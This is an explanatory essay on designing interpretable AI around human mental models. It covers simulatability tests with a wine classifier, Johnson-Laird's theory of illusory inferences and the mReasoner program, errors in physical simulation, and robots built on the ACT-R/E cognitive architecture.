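# Human Mental Models and Reasoning Errors as a Guide to Designing Interpretable AI

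## What it means to design AI around human reasoning

Interpretable AI research tries to build systems whose outputs people can understand, predict and correct. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present things in terms a person can understand. Whether an output meets that definition depends on the reader as well as the machine, so psychology is relevant to design. Psychologists have found that people often reason by building small mental models of a situation, and that this leads to predictable errors. Designers can perhaps build AI systems around this knowledge.

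A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained a small neural network to sort red wines into two grades of quality from five measurements: acetic acid (which gives a taint of vinegar), sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol. They showed its ratings to participants under the neutral labels Type 1 and Type 2. The network is right about 79% of the time. It assigns Type 1 to a sample wine with 0.19 grams of acetic acid and 140 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per litre, a pH of 3.3, 0.44 grams of sulphates per litre and 9.5% alcohol. Someone working with this classifier would want to predict its rating of the next bottle, say what change in the wine would change the rating, and notice when the rating is wrong.

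### Predicting, understanding and correcting

Researchers use the term "forward simulation" for the task of predicting the classifier's next rating. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a task in which a person receives an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Here the input, *x*, is the five measurements, and the output, *f(x)*, is the classifier's rating. The explanation, *e*, might be a feature attribution, which scores how far each measurement pushed the rating towards one type or the other. The person uses *x* and *e* to make a guess, *h(x, e)*. Rawshan and colleagues treat the person as understanding the classifier to the extent that *h(x, e)* matches *f(x)*. This is a narrow notion of understanding, but an experimenter can score it.

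The clause about the true output matters because someone can predict a classifier's outputs well without understanding the classifier. A perfect judge of wine who knew nothing about the classifier would match it 79% of the time just by giving each bottle's true grade. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, addressed this problem in their own experiments by balancing the test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. The perfect judge would score 50% on such a set, the same as chance. They also kept the cases that came with explanations separate from the test cases, because some explanations reveal the answer.

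Saying what would change the rating is counterfactual simulation, and the literature has two versions of the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim show a person an input, an output and an explanation, and ask what must change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants the original case with its output, then an edited version, and asked them to predict the new output. They chose this version because it is easier to run on a large scale than one that asks people for creative answers.

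Some invented numbers show why the original version is demanding. Suppose the classifier adds up weighted measurements and rates a wine Type 2 when the total is above zero and Type 1 when it is below. The sample wine scores −0.6, and each extra percentage point of alcohol adds 0.4. For forward simulation, a person needs only the sign of the total. To answer the counterfactual question, they must divide the total's distance from zero by the weight for alcohol: 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the alcohol must rise from 9.5% to a little over 11%. In *Rules or Weights?*, the same three researchers (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found that people were less accurate at this kind of backward reasoning than at forward simulation.

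Researchers have since applied simulation tests to language models, whose explanations are themselves text. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then tries to infer how the model would answer a new question. The scoring allows for cases where the person cannot infer anything, so an explanation can fail by misleading its reader or by covering too few new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this counterfactual test to compare feature attributions put into words with the rationales that language models write for their own answers. To save the cost of human studies, some researchers now use a second language model as the reader, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation.

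Correcting the classifier takes more than either test measures. A person can predict every one of its ratings without noticing a single mistake. To notice mistakes, the person must also judge what grade each wine deserves and have some sense of the classifier's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge a gap between simulating an AI system's outputs and making better decisions in the real world. A person can override one bad rating without knowing its cause, but changing the system so that it does not repeat the mistake requires some idea of where the mistake came from.

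### Two things called a mental model

The term "mental model" has two meanings in this field, both dating to 1983, when two books titled *Mental Models* appeared. One, by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, was fairly general, as Anderson, Howe and Tolmie point out. The other, a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, dealt with specific domains such as heat, electricity and the motion of falling objects.

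In Johnson-Laird's sense, a mental model represents one way a situation could be. A reasoner builds it from a description, perception or knowledge, and uses it to draw a conclusion. According to Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, a coin toss takes three models: one for heads, one for tails and one for neither. They credit the initial idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind constructs "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide decisions. Running a model forward step by step is called mental simulation. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, gives the example of a glass of water spilt on a table. People can imagine the water spreading and judge with reasonable accuracy whether it will run over the edge. Johnson-Laird's theory also predicts illusory inferences, in which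 nearly everyone confidently draws a conclusion that does not follow from the premises.

In the other sense, a mental model is what a user believes about how a machine behaves, and the user relies on it to predict what the machine will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter of the 1983 collection, Norman distinguishes this model from the accurate account of the machine that a designer or teacher might draw up. The user's model has to work, but it need not be correct and usually is not. Norman watched experienced people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear key several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit was wasteful but made some sense, because a rule that worked on every calculator meant they did not have to remember what each one needed.

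Such beliefs have measurable effects. Gentner describes a study in which Kempton interviewed people and found that they held two models of home heating. Some think the thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others think, correctly for most household systems, that it sets a target temperature while the furnace runs at a constant rate. Kempton then looked at thermostat records from real homes. Some families changed the setting twice a day, as the correct model would suggest. Others adjusted it constantly, sometimes to extremely high temperatures, which makes sense only under the valve model and burns a great deal of fuel.

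A US National Research Council report, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, has a heading worth remembering whenever the term "mental models" comes up: "Models of what, held by whom?"

### Where the two meet

To predict what the wine classifier will do, a person has to apply their beliefs about it to a particular wine and work out what follows, so the limits of human reasoning apply. Norman observed that people's ability to "run" their models of machines is severely limited, that they forget details, and that they confuse similar devices. Gentner adds that people rely on qualitative relations, such as "more of this means more of that", and seldom on exact quantities. Such relations are enough when all of a wine's measurements push its rating in the same direction. But when high alcohol pushes the rating up and strong vinegar taint pushes it down, a person who knows only those directions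 cannot tell which effect is larger.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how closely the two senses of "mental model" can be connected. In Gentner's account, the operators saw that the reactor's coolant was at high pressure, concluded that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts off. In fact the level was dangerously low, and the remaining coolant was turning to steam, which raised the pressure. One could equally say that the operators' model lacked a link from low coolant to high pressure, or that they reasoned from a single possibility and did not consider another that fitted the same reading. Gentner sees value in joining the two lines of research, and cites evidence that long-term beliefs about causes influence the temporary models people set up during quick tasks.

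The connection also makes prediction tests useful for finding out what users believe about a system. People often cannot put their model of it into words, so asking them directly is not enough. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme on explainable AI, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) consider it promising to have people predict an AI system's decisions and then interview them.

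People who know little about a machine often understand it by analogy. Kempton's valve believers compared the furnace to a gas pedal or a tap. When a machine makes judgements, people can easily use themselves as the analogy. Projection means predicting what a machine will do by assuming that it judges as oneself does, or finds hard what people find hard. A wine drinker who dislikes vinegar will expect the classifier to mark down a vinegary wine. If a bottle seems easy to grade, the same drinker may assume that the classifier will get it right. Both guesses may be correct, but the classifier has only five numbers to use and cannot taste the wine. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan and colleagues used neutral labels partly to reduce the influence of participants' existing beliefs about wine and mushrooms.

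### Process likeness and error likeness

Projection should work better the more closely the machine resembles the person. A machine has process likeness if it reaches its answers by steps like those people use, and error likeness if it fails on the same cases as people and in the same way.

A pocket calculator doesn't share people's mental models of arithmetic or their reasoning errors. It works on binary digits in electronic registers. People make mistakes such as forgetting to carry, while a calculator goes wrong for reasons such as running out of digits, so that one divided by three and multiplied by three may come out as 0.9999999.

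A program can copy human mistakes without any human thinking. When a ball is whirled on a string and released, it flies off in a straight line, at a tangent to the circle, but Gentner reports that a fair proportion of college students expect it to keep curving. A program that stored one such student's answers and repeated them on request would make exactly the same errors on those questions without modelling the ball or the string. But it would have no answer to a new question about a ball blown through a circular tube, where students tend to make the same mistake.

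Many researchers train a machine learning program on people's decisions until its outputs resemble theirs. Rawshan and colleagues contrast that approach with a cognitive model, a computer program that reproduces the steps, limits and errors of human thinking on a task. Craik had noticed the same difference between matching a process's outputs and matching how it works. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and gears that gave the right tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

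A program can also reason the way people do without making the same errors. Johnson-Laird and Ragni trace illusory inferences to quick, intuitive models that represent only what is true in each possibility, and they say that slower deliberation can correct the result. A program that built mental models as people do, but always deliberated and never ran short of memory, would avoid those errors. A designer who wants a machine to reason like a person therefore has to decide whether to copy people's limits on deliberation and memory too.

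### A blueprint or a description of the reader

A designer can use knowledge of human reasoning either as a blueprint for the machine or as a description of the people who need to understand it. For example, a household might turn its thermostat up high to warm the house quickly, believing that the furnace burns harder at higher settings. An engineer could use that belief as a blueprint and build a furnace that works this way, or use it as a description of the household and redesign only the dial, so that nobody mistakes it for a valve.

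Gentner writes that designers who understand typical wrong models can produce materials less likely to trigger errors. Broniatowski (2021) also designs around the reader, drawing requirements from experimental psychology in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. Broniatowski separates an explanation, which describes the mechanism behind an output, from an interpretation, which tells users what the output means for their purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software has detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. People differ in how much technical detail they can use, and Broniatowski concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different types of users, which may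 require more than one description of the reader.

There are three views on how AI design should relate to human reasoning. The first is that designers should build machines that reason as people do, so that people can follow them. The second is that a machine can work in any way internally, as long as its explanations allow for the errors readers tend to make. The third is that designers do better to set aside theories of human reasoning, both as a blueprint and as a description.

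## How people reason with mental models and where this goes wrong

A designer who wants to copy human reasoning, or to allow for its errors, needs a theory that predicts what people will conclude from given information. Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models does this for a fair range of problems. It explains how people build models of possibilities and draw conclusions from them. It also predicts when they will make errors, in enough detail for a computer program to find new errors before experiments reveal them.

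### Building models of possibilities

*Toward a Unified Theory of Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird and Khemlani, 2014) describes the theory one principle at a time. Someone who hears that a triangle is on the right of a circle builds a single model of that arrangement. The model stands for every scene that fits the description, so the size of the shapes and the distance between them play no part in the reasoning. If the person then hears that a square is on the right of the triangle, they add it to the end of the row. They can now see that the square is on the right of the circle, which nobody told them.

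Descriptions with "or" require more models. "There is a triangle or a circle, or both" requires three models: a triangle alone, a circle alone, and the two together, while "a triangle or a circle, but not both" requires only the first two. Each extra model takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they think. The theory therefore predicts that people find it harder to reason from "or both" than from "but not both", and experiments support this.

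Most people fail to draw a valid conclusion from two such statements together. Suppose that June is in Wales or Charles is in Scotland, but not both, and that Charles is in Scotland or Kate is in Ireland, but not both. Only two possibilities fit. If Charles is in Scotland, June is not in Wales and Kate is not in Ireland. If he is anywhere else, June is in Wales and Kate is in Ireland. In an experiment with members of the public, 25% of participants drew valid conclusions from problems like this one. Fewer than 10% did when "or both" replaced "but not both". Just under a third of all answers described only one possibility, as if the participant had stopped after finding one that fitted.

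Johnson-Laird and Khemlani think intuition works this way in general. People prefer to consider one possibility at a time. When they reason intuitively, they build one model and read a conclusion off it, without storing anything in working memory along the way. Deliberation uses working memory, which lets them look for other models that fit the same information. A conclusion that holds in every model must be true, while one that holds in only some of them is merely possible.

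A counterexample is a model that fits the information but not the conclusion. For instance, suppose there are five students in a room, and at least three of them jog, at least three write and at least three dance. Must one of them do all three? Most people first imagine a case in which someone does. In one counterexample, two students jog and write, one jogs and dances, one writes and dances, and one only dances. Each activity then has three students, but nobody does all three.

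People can find counterexamples but often don't look for them. If Ann is a blood relative of Beth, and Beth is a blood relative of Cal, many adults conclude that Ann is a blood relative of Cal. They picture three siblings, or three generations of a family. But Ann and Cal could be Beth's parents. In one study, participants correctly rejected 92% of conclusions that contradicted the premises, but only 74% of those that were possible without being certain. This is what we would expect if people test a conclusion by checking whether it fits a model they already have in mind.

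Knowledge also affects which models people build. "If she played a musical instrument then it wasn't the flute" has the same grammar as many other "if" sentences, but people don't consider the possibility that she played the flute but no instrument, because they know that a flute is an instrument. To predict how people will reason from a sentence, we therefore need some idea of what they know about its subject.

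### What the models leave out

The theory's most surprising predictions come from the principle of truth (Johnson-Laird and Savary, 1999, *Illusory inferences*). To save working memory, people represent what is true and leave out what is false. If they are told that a hand of cards contains a king or an ace, but not both, they build one model with a king and another with an ace. They build no model of the hands that the statement rules out. Within each model, they also leave out the part of the statement that is false in that case, so the model with the king does not include the absence of an ace.

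A fully explicit model includes what is absent from a possibility as well as what is present. For "a king or an ace, but not both", the two fully explicit models are "king, no ace" and "ace, no king". According to the theory, people make a mental note of what is absent but soon forget it unless the problem is very simple. They can still represent a negative fact when it is true, so someone who learns that there is no king will include that in their model.

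Leaving out what is false usually does no harm. The following problem is an exception. Exactly one of these two statements is true of a particular hand of cards:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.

Is the hand more likely to contain a king or an ace?

A person's models of the king statement are a king, an ace, and a king with an ace. Their models of the queen statement are a queen, an ace, and a queen with an ace. Since one statement or the other is true, they simply put the two lists together. The ace on its own appears in both lists, so this leaves five models:

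- king
- ace
- king and ace
- queen
- queen and ace

The ace appears in three of the five models and the king in two. People tend to judge whatever appears in more models to be more likely, so they choose the ace. Counting like this is risky even when the models are right, because they may not be equally probable.

Here the models are wrong. If exactly one statement is true, the other is false. For "queen or ace, or both" to be false, the hand must have no queen and no ace. For "king or ace, or both" to be false, it must have no king and no ace. Whichever statement is false, there is no ace. Going through every combination of the three cards gives the same answer:

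| Cards in the hand | "King or ace, or both" | "Queen or ace, or both" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King only | True | False | Yes |
| Queen only | False | True | Yes |
| King and queen | True | True | No |
| None of the three | False | False | No |
| Ace only | True | True | No |
| King and ace | True | True | No |
| Queen and ace | True | True | No |
| All three | True | True | No |

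The hand must contain either a king or a queen, but not both, and it cannot contain an ace. The king is therefore more likely than the ace.

Johnson-Laird came across this kind of error by accident while testing a program he had written, which could reason with either mental models or fully explicit ones. Given a similar problem, the program used mental models to reach a conclusion that seemed obvious to him, but rejected that conclusion when it used fully explicit models. He spent some time looking for a bug, then worked the problem out by hand and found that the program was right to reject the conclusion.

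### Do people make the predicted errors?

Johnson-Laird and Savary (1996), in *Illusory Inferences about Probabilities*, gave the king-and-ace problem to 24 Princeton students with no training in logic. Of these students, 75% chose the ace, 21% chose the king, and 4% thought the two cards equally likely. The students also answered a second illusion and two control problems, on which mental models lead to the right answer. They were right on 71% of the controls and 17% of the illusions. On at least one illusion, 21 of the 24 chose a card that could not be in the hand.

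In a second experiment, 20 students marked the probability of each card on a scale from "impossible" to "certain". They were right on 13% of the illusions and 64% of the controls. The theory correctly predicted 56% of the answers to the illusions, so many answers were wrong in ways it did not predict. Other results fit the theory better. Students gave correct answers 83% of the time when a control problem needed one model, compared with 52% when it needed two. Most of their marks fell at "impossible", "50/50" or "certain", as one would expect if people were looking at one or two models and checking whether a card was in none, half or all of them.

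The 1999 experiments produced even stronger illusions. Johnson-Laird and Savary told 16 students that if there is a king then there is an ace, or else if there isn't a king then there is an ace. They added that there is a king, and asked what follows. All 16 concluded that there is an ace. But "or else" means that one of the two "if" statements may be false, and if the first is false, there can be a king without an ace. The students were just as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, with average confidence of 4.4 out of 5 on the illusions and 4.3 on the control problems.

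Careless reading does not seem to explain this. Bonnie Meyer asked people to think aloud while they worked on the problems and warned some of them that the problems could be tricky. The warning slowed those people down, but they still made the errors. One participant went over the statements several times, kept reaching the same wrong conclusion, and said that "something is wrong somewhere – I don't know what it is".

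A more serious objection is that people might understand the statements differently from the experimenters and reason correctly from what they understood. Several experts suggested that people read the "if" problem like computer code, as "if there is a king, then there is an ace; otherwise, if there is no king, there is an ace." On that reading, there must be an ace. Johnson-Laird and Savary tested this with 20 visitors to a puzzle website. They presented the two "if" statements as separate clues and said that one was true and the other false. Fifteen of the 20 still concluded that there was an ace.

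Another experiment avoided "if". Forty students learned that only one of two statements was true: "Albert is here or Betty is here, or both" and "Charlie is here or Betty is here, or both". They also learned that Albert and Charlie were absent, and 85% concluded that Betty was there. But her presence would make both statements true and her absence would make both false, so the information contradicts itself. When the experimenters instead said that Albert and Betty were absent, 98% correctly concluded that Charlie was there.

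Perhaps the best evidence against misreading as the cause comes from an experiment that used the same two statements for an illusion and its control. Participants were told that one statement was true and the other false. The statements were "There is a king or an ace in the hand, or both" and "There is a queen and an ace in the hand." Nearly everyone said the hand could contain a queen and an ace, which is wrong because both statements would then be true. Nearly everyone also said, correctly, that it could contain a king and an ace. If the wording had confused people, it is hard to see why they would get only one of the questions wrong.

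Most of these experiments were small, but the effect is large enough to show up clearly. Many used students at one American university, but the effect has also appeared elsewhere. At the University of Padua, fewer than 2% of nearly a thousand prospective students avoided the error. Illusions also occur outside the laboratory. Johnson-Laird and Savary searched the web for "or else if" and found a professor's warning that either an unexcused absence would get a grade of zero, or else if the absence was excused, other work would count. The professor meant both rules to apply. Taken literally, "or else" means that one of them may not apply, but presumably the students understood what was meant.

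### Getting people to consider what is false

If people make these errors because they leave out what is false, drawing their attention to it should help. Newsome and Johnson-Laird (1996), in *An Antidote to Illusory Inferences?*, had people think of cases that would make the statements false before they tried the problems, and this reduced the illusions. Changing the wording from "only one of the following is true" to "only one of the following is false" also reduced them.

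In experiments on statements with "all", "some" and "none", Yang and Johnson-Laird taught participants a checking procedure. On the card problem, participants would first suppose that the king statement is true and the queen statement false, and check whether there can be an ace. They would then suppose the reverse and check again. There can't be an ace in either case. With this training, people did as well on the illusions as on the controls.

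The remedy does not always work so well. Psychologists at Princeton later tried it on illusions made only from "and" and "or". In one problem, exactly one of two statements about some candies was true: "you have the blue candies and the red candies", and "you have the red candies or else the orange candies, but not both". The question was whether someone could have only the blue and the red. Most people said yes, but having only those candies would make both statements true.

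Seventeen students answered two sets of such problems. Between the sets, some received a worked example and instructions to check that each of their answers made one statement true and the other false. Their accuracy on the illusions rose from 13% to 38%. The other students filled in an unrelated survey instead, and their accuracy fell from 16% to 8%. The instructions clearly helped, but even 38% is below the roughly 50% that guessing would give on these yes-or-no questions. The researchers had earlier tried the same instructions online and found no effect. They suspected that the online participants had not followed the instructions closely.

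The same researchers also tried building the remedy into the question instead of giving people instructions. They defined an entrée as one meat course and one vegetable course, then gave two statements about a meal, one true and one false: "one course is meat and one course is salad", and "one course is salad, or else one course is vegetables". To decide whether an entrée was possible, people had to consider both statements together. They answered correctly 78% of the time, compared with 61% when the question just listed the courses. The same approach did not help with statements about who was standing in front of whom, where 52% of answers were correct with the extra step and 61% without it. The researchers think that having to consider what was false made this problem harder because it gave people too many arrangements to keep track of.

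### A program that reasons and errs like people

The theory is now part of a program called mReasoner, which builds models, draws conclusions and sometimes looks for counterexamples. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2016), in *How people differ in syllogistic reasoning*, tested it on syllogisms, arguments that combine two statements about "all", "some" or "none". There are 64 possible pairs of statements. One example is:

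- All of the architects are bankers.
- Some of the bankers are not chefs.

The program might start with a model of three architects who are also bankers, one of whom is not a chef, and a separate chef. From this it concludes that some of the architects are not chefs. About half of people who try this problem give that answer. The program may then look for a counterexample by making all three architects chefs and adding another banker who is neither an architect nor a chef. Both statements are still true, but every architect is now a chef. The right answer is that nothing definite follows, and only about a fifth of university students give it.

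Four settings control how the program behaves. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *Reasoning About Properties*, gave them simpler names than they had in the earlier paper:

- Size sets how many individuals a model tends to contain. The program draws a number at random for each model, so it does not always build the same one.
- Atypicality is the probability that the program considers every kind of individual that a statement allows. For "all of the architects are bankers", the typical individual is an architect who is a banker, but there may also be bankers who are not architects.
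- Search is the probability that the program looks for a counterexample.
- Reconclude is the probability that, after finding one, the program tries a weaker conclusion, such as "some" in place of "all". Otherwise it answers that nothing follows.

The program looks for counterexamples by adding an individual to the model, splitting one individual into two, or moving a property from one individual to another. People did the same things when psychologists let them work with cut-out shapes.

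The settings let the program imitate different people. In the 2016 paper, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird used the answers of 20 Columbia University students to all 64 syllogisms. They ran the program with 1,512 combinations of settings to find the one that best matched the students' answers. The students fell into three groups. For the most intuitive group, the best-matching program built models of about two individuals and looked for counterexamples with a probability of 0.4. For the most deliberative group, it built equally small models but always looked for counterexamples. Two students could therefore build the same initial model of a problem and give different answers because only one of them looked for counterexamples.

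The correlation between the program's answers and an individual student's averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. The average accounts for about half of the variation in a student's answers, which is a good match for something as variable as one person's reasoning. But the researchers picked the program's settings after seeing the answers, so the match does not show how well the program would predict new answers. The program also makes the wrong prediction for some syllogisms, such as the one that combines "some of the bankers are not architects" with "all of the chefs are bankers". Other theories can do about as well. In *Improving Cognitive Models for Syllogistic Reasoning*, mReasoner was one of the three best programs at capturing people's answers, and one of the other two relied on rules of thumb about probability.

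The later version of mReasoner covers more than 200 kinds of inference, including some with "most" and "more than half". People often get one of these wrong. Told that more than half of the architects are bankers, they conclude that more than half of the bankers are architects. This is true if there are three architects and two of them are the only bankers. But if there are also two bankers who are not architects, only half of the bankers are architects. In the same way, a user might read that more than half of the wine classifier's mistakes involve high-alcohol wines, and wrongly conclude that it misclassifies more than half of all high-alcohol wines.

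### Imagining physical events

People also run their models forward to see what will happen. Johnson-Laird and Khemlani describe an experiment in which participants had to explain how to rearrange the cars of a train using a track with a siding. To reverse the train, one can leave a single car on the left of the track and put the rest on the siding. While cars remain on the siding, one moves the car on the left to the right and replaces it with another from the siding. Finally, one moves the last car to the right.

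Participants had no track in front of them, so they had to imagine the moves. They did very well with trains of eight cars. When their instructions had to work for trains of any length, they did worse on the rearrangements that needed more instructions or moved more cars at a time, as the researchers had predicted. They also preferred instructions like "keep going until the siding is empty" to instructions that specified how many times to repeat a move. Someone who imagines the moves can see when the siding is empty, whereas working out the number of repetitions takes some algebra. The best participant solved every problem, while the worst solved a third of the eight-car problems and none of the general ones.

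To study how people imagine machines, the psychologist Mary Hegarty showed participants diagrams of ropes and pulleys and asked how a particular pulley would move when someone pulled the rope. In the real device, all the parts move at once, but people seem to work through them one at a time, starting from the rope and following the chain of causes. Participants were slower and made more mistakes with pulleys further along the chain. They also looked mainly at the pulley in question and the parts that came before it. This suggests that people will find a mechanism harder to predict when there are more steps between the cause and the part they care about.

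Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum explain mistakes about physical events differently. They suggest that people mentally simulate how objects move, much as a video game's physics engine does. People don't know exactly where every object is, so they run the simulation several times with slightly different positions and go by how often each outcome occurs. The researchers tested this with towers of blocks. People tended to think that stable but only just balanced towers would fall. The simulation made the same mistake, because moving the blocks slightly was usually enough to bring the tower down. People can therefore have roughly the right physics and still make predictable errors, if this account is correct. This account would not explain why many students expect a ball whirled on a string to keep curving after its release, since small errors about the ball's position would not bend its path.

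Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found another error that is hard to explain this way. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely it was that one event would happen, or that two events would both happen. People often rated the pair as more likely than one of the events in it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. If someone imagines a scene ten times and a ball hits a block in six of them, the ball can't hit the block and then fall off the table in more than six. Anyone who judged likelihood by counting the outcomes of complete simulations would therefore never rate the pair higher.

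Bass and colleagues replied that people save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant to the question, not the complete scene. People may include an object when asked about two events that they leave out when asked about one, so their answers to the two questions can be inconsistent. A model that Bass and colleagues built on this idea matched people's judgements closely. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues see the errors as a challenge to simulation theories more generally. Partial simulation is a plausible answer, and it fits what Hegarty found with pulleys. But it predicts errors in a new scene only if researchers can specify beforehand which objects people will ignore. The principle of truth has an advantage here, because it predicts what people will leave out of any statement with "or".

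### What a designer could use

A designer can therefore check a text for illusions before anyone reads it. Johnson-Laird and Savary used their program to search a vast number of inferences for cases in which mental models and fully explicit models led to different conclusions. Such cases were fairly rare, so a designer who did the same with an AI system's explanations might have only a few sentences to rewrite.

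The wine classifier could show a message saying that exactly one of these two conditions is met: "high in alcohol or low in acetic acid, or both", and "high in sulphates or low in acetic acid, or both". This has the same structure as the king-and-ace problem, with low acetic acid in place of the ace. The theory predicts that most readers will think the wine is probably low in acetic acid, which is impossible. A clearer message would give the same information without leaving readers to work out what is false: "This wine is not low in acetic acid. It is high in alcohol or high in sulphates, but not both."

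Knowing the cause of an error helps in choosing a remedy. When people leave out what is false, a designer can state it. When there are too many possibilities to keep in mind, a diagram may help. Students who saw problems like the one about June, Charles and Kate as electrical circuit diagrams were faster and more accurate than those who read them as sentences, although they still tended to overlook possibilities. When people settle on the first model that comes to mind, a hint at another may be enough, such as a reminder in the problem about Ann, Beth and Cal that people can be related by marriage. Telling readers to be careful probably works less well than any of these, since people in Meyer's study who knew that the problems were tricky still got them wrong.

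A designer also has to decide what counts as an error. In standard logic, "there is a triangle" implies "there is a triangle or a square, or both", but most people would find that conclusion strange. In *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning*, Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2024) argue that people are right to reject it, because nothing in the premise suggests that there might be a square. They no longer treat logic as the standard for everyday reasoning. A system that corrected its users every time they departed from logic would therefore correct some sensible reasoning. It is safer to correct people who choose the ace, because no possible hand contains it and they are wrong by either standard.

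Even a well-understood error won't affect every reader. Some of the students in the syllogism study looked for counterexamples and others mostly did not, so the same explanation could mislead one person and not another. The experiments give a designer a good idea of how many people will make a mistake, but predicting whether a particular user will make it also requires knowing something about how that user reasons.

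## First view: build machines that reason as people do

Some designers want to build machines that reason as people do. Schultz (2007), in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, argued for doing this with robots. A typical robot represents position and movement as matrices of numbers, while people think in terms like "behind the box" or "on your left". Schultz proposed that robots make decisions using cognitive models of human skills. He hypothesised that people would then find a robot's behaviour easier to anticipate, and would recognise and repair its mistakes sooner, but he did not test this.

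The hypothesis rests on what we might call the argument from likeness:

1. People predict what others will do by using their own reasoning as a stand-in for the other person's.
2. This works when the other person reasons as they do.
3. So if a machine reasons as people do, people can predict it in the same way, and when it fails, it will fail in ways they recognise.

For example, people know that a colleague who takes a long phone call may lose their place in a task, because it happens to them too. If a robot's memory worked the same way, they would know to remind it where it had left off. A conventional robot would not lose its place like this, but it might stop because bright sunlight had interfered with a sensor, and its owner would have no reason to expect that.

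### Does the argument hold?

Psychologists disagree about how people predict one another's behaviour. Some think that children learn concepts and causal laws about other people. Others emphasise abilities that mature in the brain, such as simulating someone else's thinking. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes a cognitive model that combines the two. In one task, a kitten moves from one box to another while a girl is out of the room. When she returns, she wants to put a piece of fish under the empty box, and the model has to predict which box she will choose. It first works out where she thinks the kitten is, then runs its own decision-making process using her belief and her goal. Only about a quarter of children aged around four years and nine months can make this kind of prediction, and the model matched that figure. But Trafton and colleagues say they would need more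 data to rule out other explanations.

The argument from likeness can hold either way. If people rely on general rules about others, such as "people forget things when someone interrupts them", those rules would apply to a human-like machine too. It matters more whether people treat a machine as they would a person. In the experiments in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (2023), participants followed spoken instructions that could be interpreted from their own viewpoint or their partner's. They used their own viewpoint more often with a computer than with a human partner, and more often with a computer that seemed modern and capable than with one that seemed outdated. Perhaps they expected a capable computer to allow for their viewpoint. A machine could therefore reason just like a person and still surprise users who don't try to consider its viewpoint.

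Even if a machine reasons exactly as a person does, the two can misunderstand each other when they have different information. Schultz imagines an astronaut who can see only one wrench and says to a robot, "Pass me the wrench." The robot can see two, so it has to reason from what the astronaut can see to choose the right one. And if the astronaut doesn't know about the second wrench, they can't predict that the robot might pass it to them.

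People also reason differently from one another. A machine that always looked for counterexamples, like the most deliberative students in the syllogism study, would sometimes surprise people who reason more intuitively.

People can expect a machine to fail in familiar ways only in the parts that resemble a person. In Trafton and colleagues' system, computer vision software identifies objects in raw images, and a separate cognitive model determines what the robot does with that information. If the software mistakes a shadow for a box, the robot may reason about the box much as a person would, but a person would not have seen a box there.

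### Robots with human limits

ACT-R/E is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building cognitive models. Trafton and colleagues adapted it for robots from an older architecture, ACT-R, which stores facts and rules. Each fact has an activation, which is higher if the program has used the fact often or recently, or if the fact is related to the current situation. The program also adds a little random noise to the activation. Activation represents the log-odds that the program will need the fact, so an activation of 0 means even odds and an activation of 2 means a probability of about 88%. The program takes longer to retrieve facts with low activation, and it forgets a fact when the activation is too low to retrieve it at all.

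Trafton and colleagues write that ACT-R/E's strength is "modeling cognition, not optimality". Robots can navigate with mapping algorithms that are far more accurate than ACT-R/E's spatial reasoning, but those algorithms don't help explain why people consistently think they are closer to landmarks than they are.

In one experiment, 39 people memorised a story like a soap opera plot and retold it, and the researchers interrupted half of them. A cognitive model of the same task lost its place when the activation of its last step fell too low. The number of times it needed help was within 3% of the human number. The researchers then put the model on a robot that listened to 22 new people tell the story. For 11 of them, the robot repeated the last thing they had said whenever the model predicted they had forgotten it. It helped everyone who seemed to need help and seldom interrupted anyone who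 did not. Those it helped found the robot more natural and useful than the others did.

In another experiment, a robot and a person were on patrol when new orders sent them west, but the person headed south. The robot simulated different beliefs the person might have, inferred that the person had forgotten the change, and reminded them of it. People rated this robot's intelligence 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for a robot that only corrected the person and 2.8 for one that followed them without comment.

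These experiments support using a cognitive model to predict people, but they don't show that people can predict a robot that has one, which the argument from likeness depends on. A user can find a robot natural and intelligent without being able to predict what it will do next.

Trafton and colleagues also built a robot that played hide and seek. They based it on a child of three and a half, who learned over 15 games to hide inside or under things. The child almost never hid behind anything, perhaps because that requires imagining what the seeker can see. The program learned in a similar way and reproduced the child's choices. When the robot was the seeker, it looked where it would have hidden, which is a simple form of projection. Visitors to the laboratory enjoyed playing with it, but the researchers counted its hiding as successful only if a visitor had to look in more than one place.

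Building a robot on a cognitive architecture does not guarantee that it reasons as people do, either. Trafton and colleagues point out that an architecture like theirs can run any computation, so researchers cannot evaluate it as a whole. They have to compare each model built on it with data from people doing the same task.

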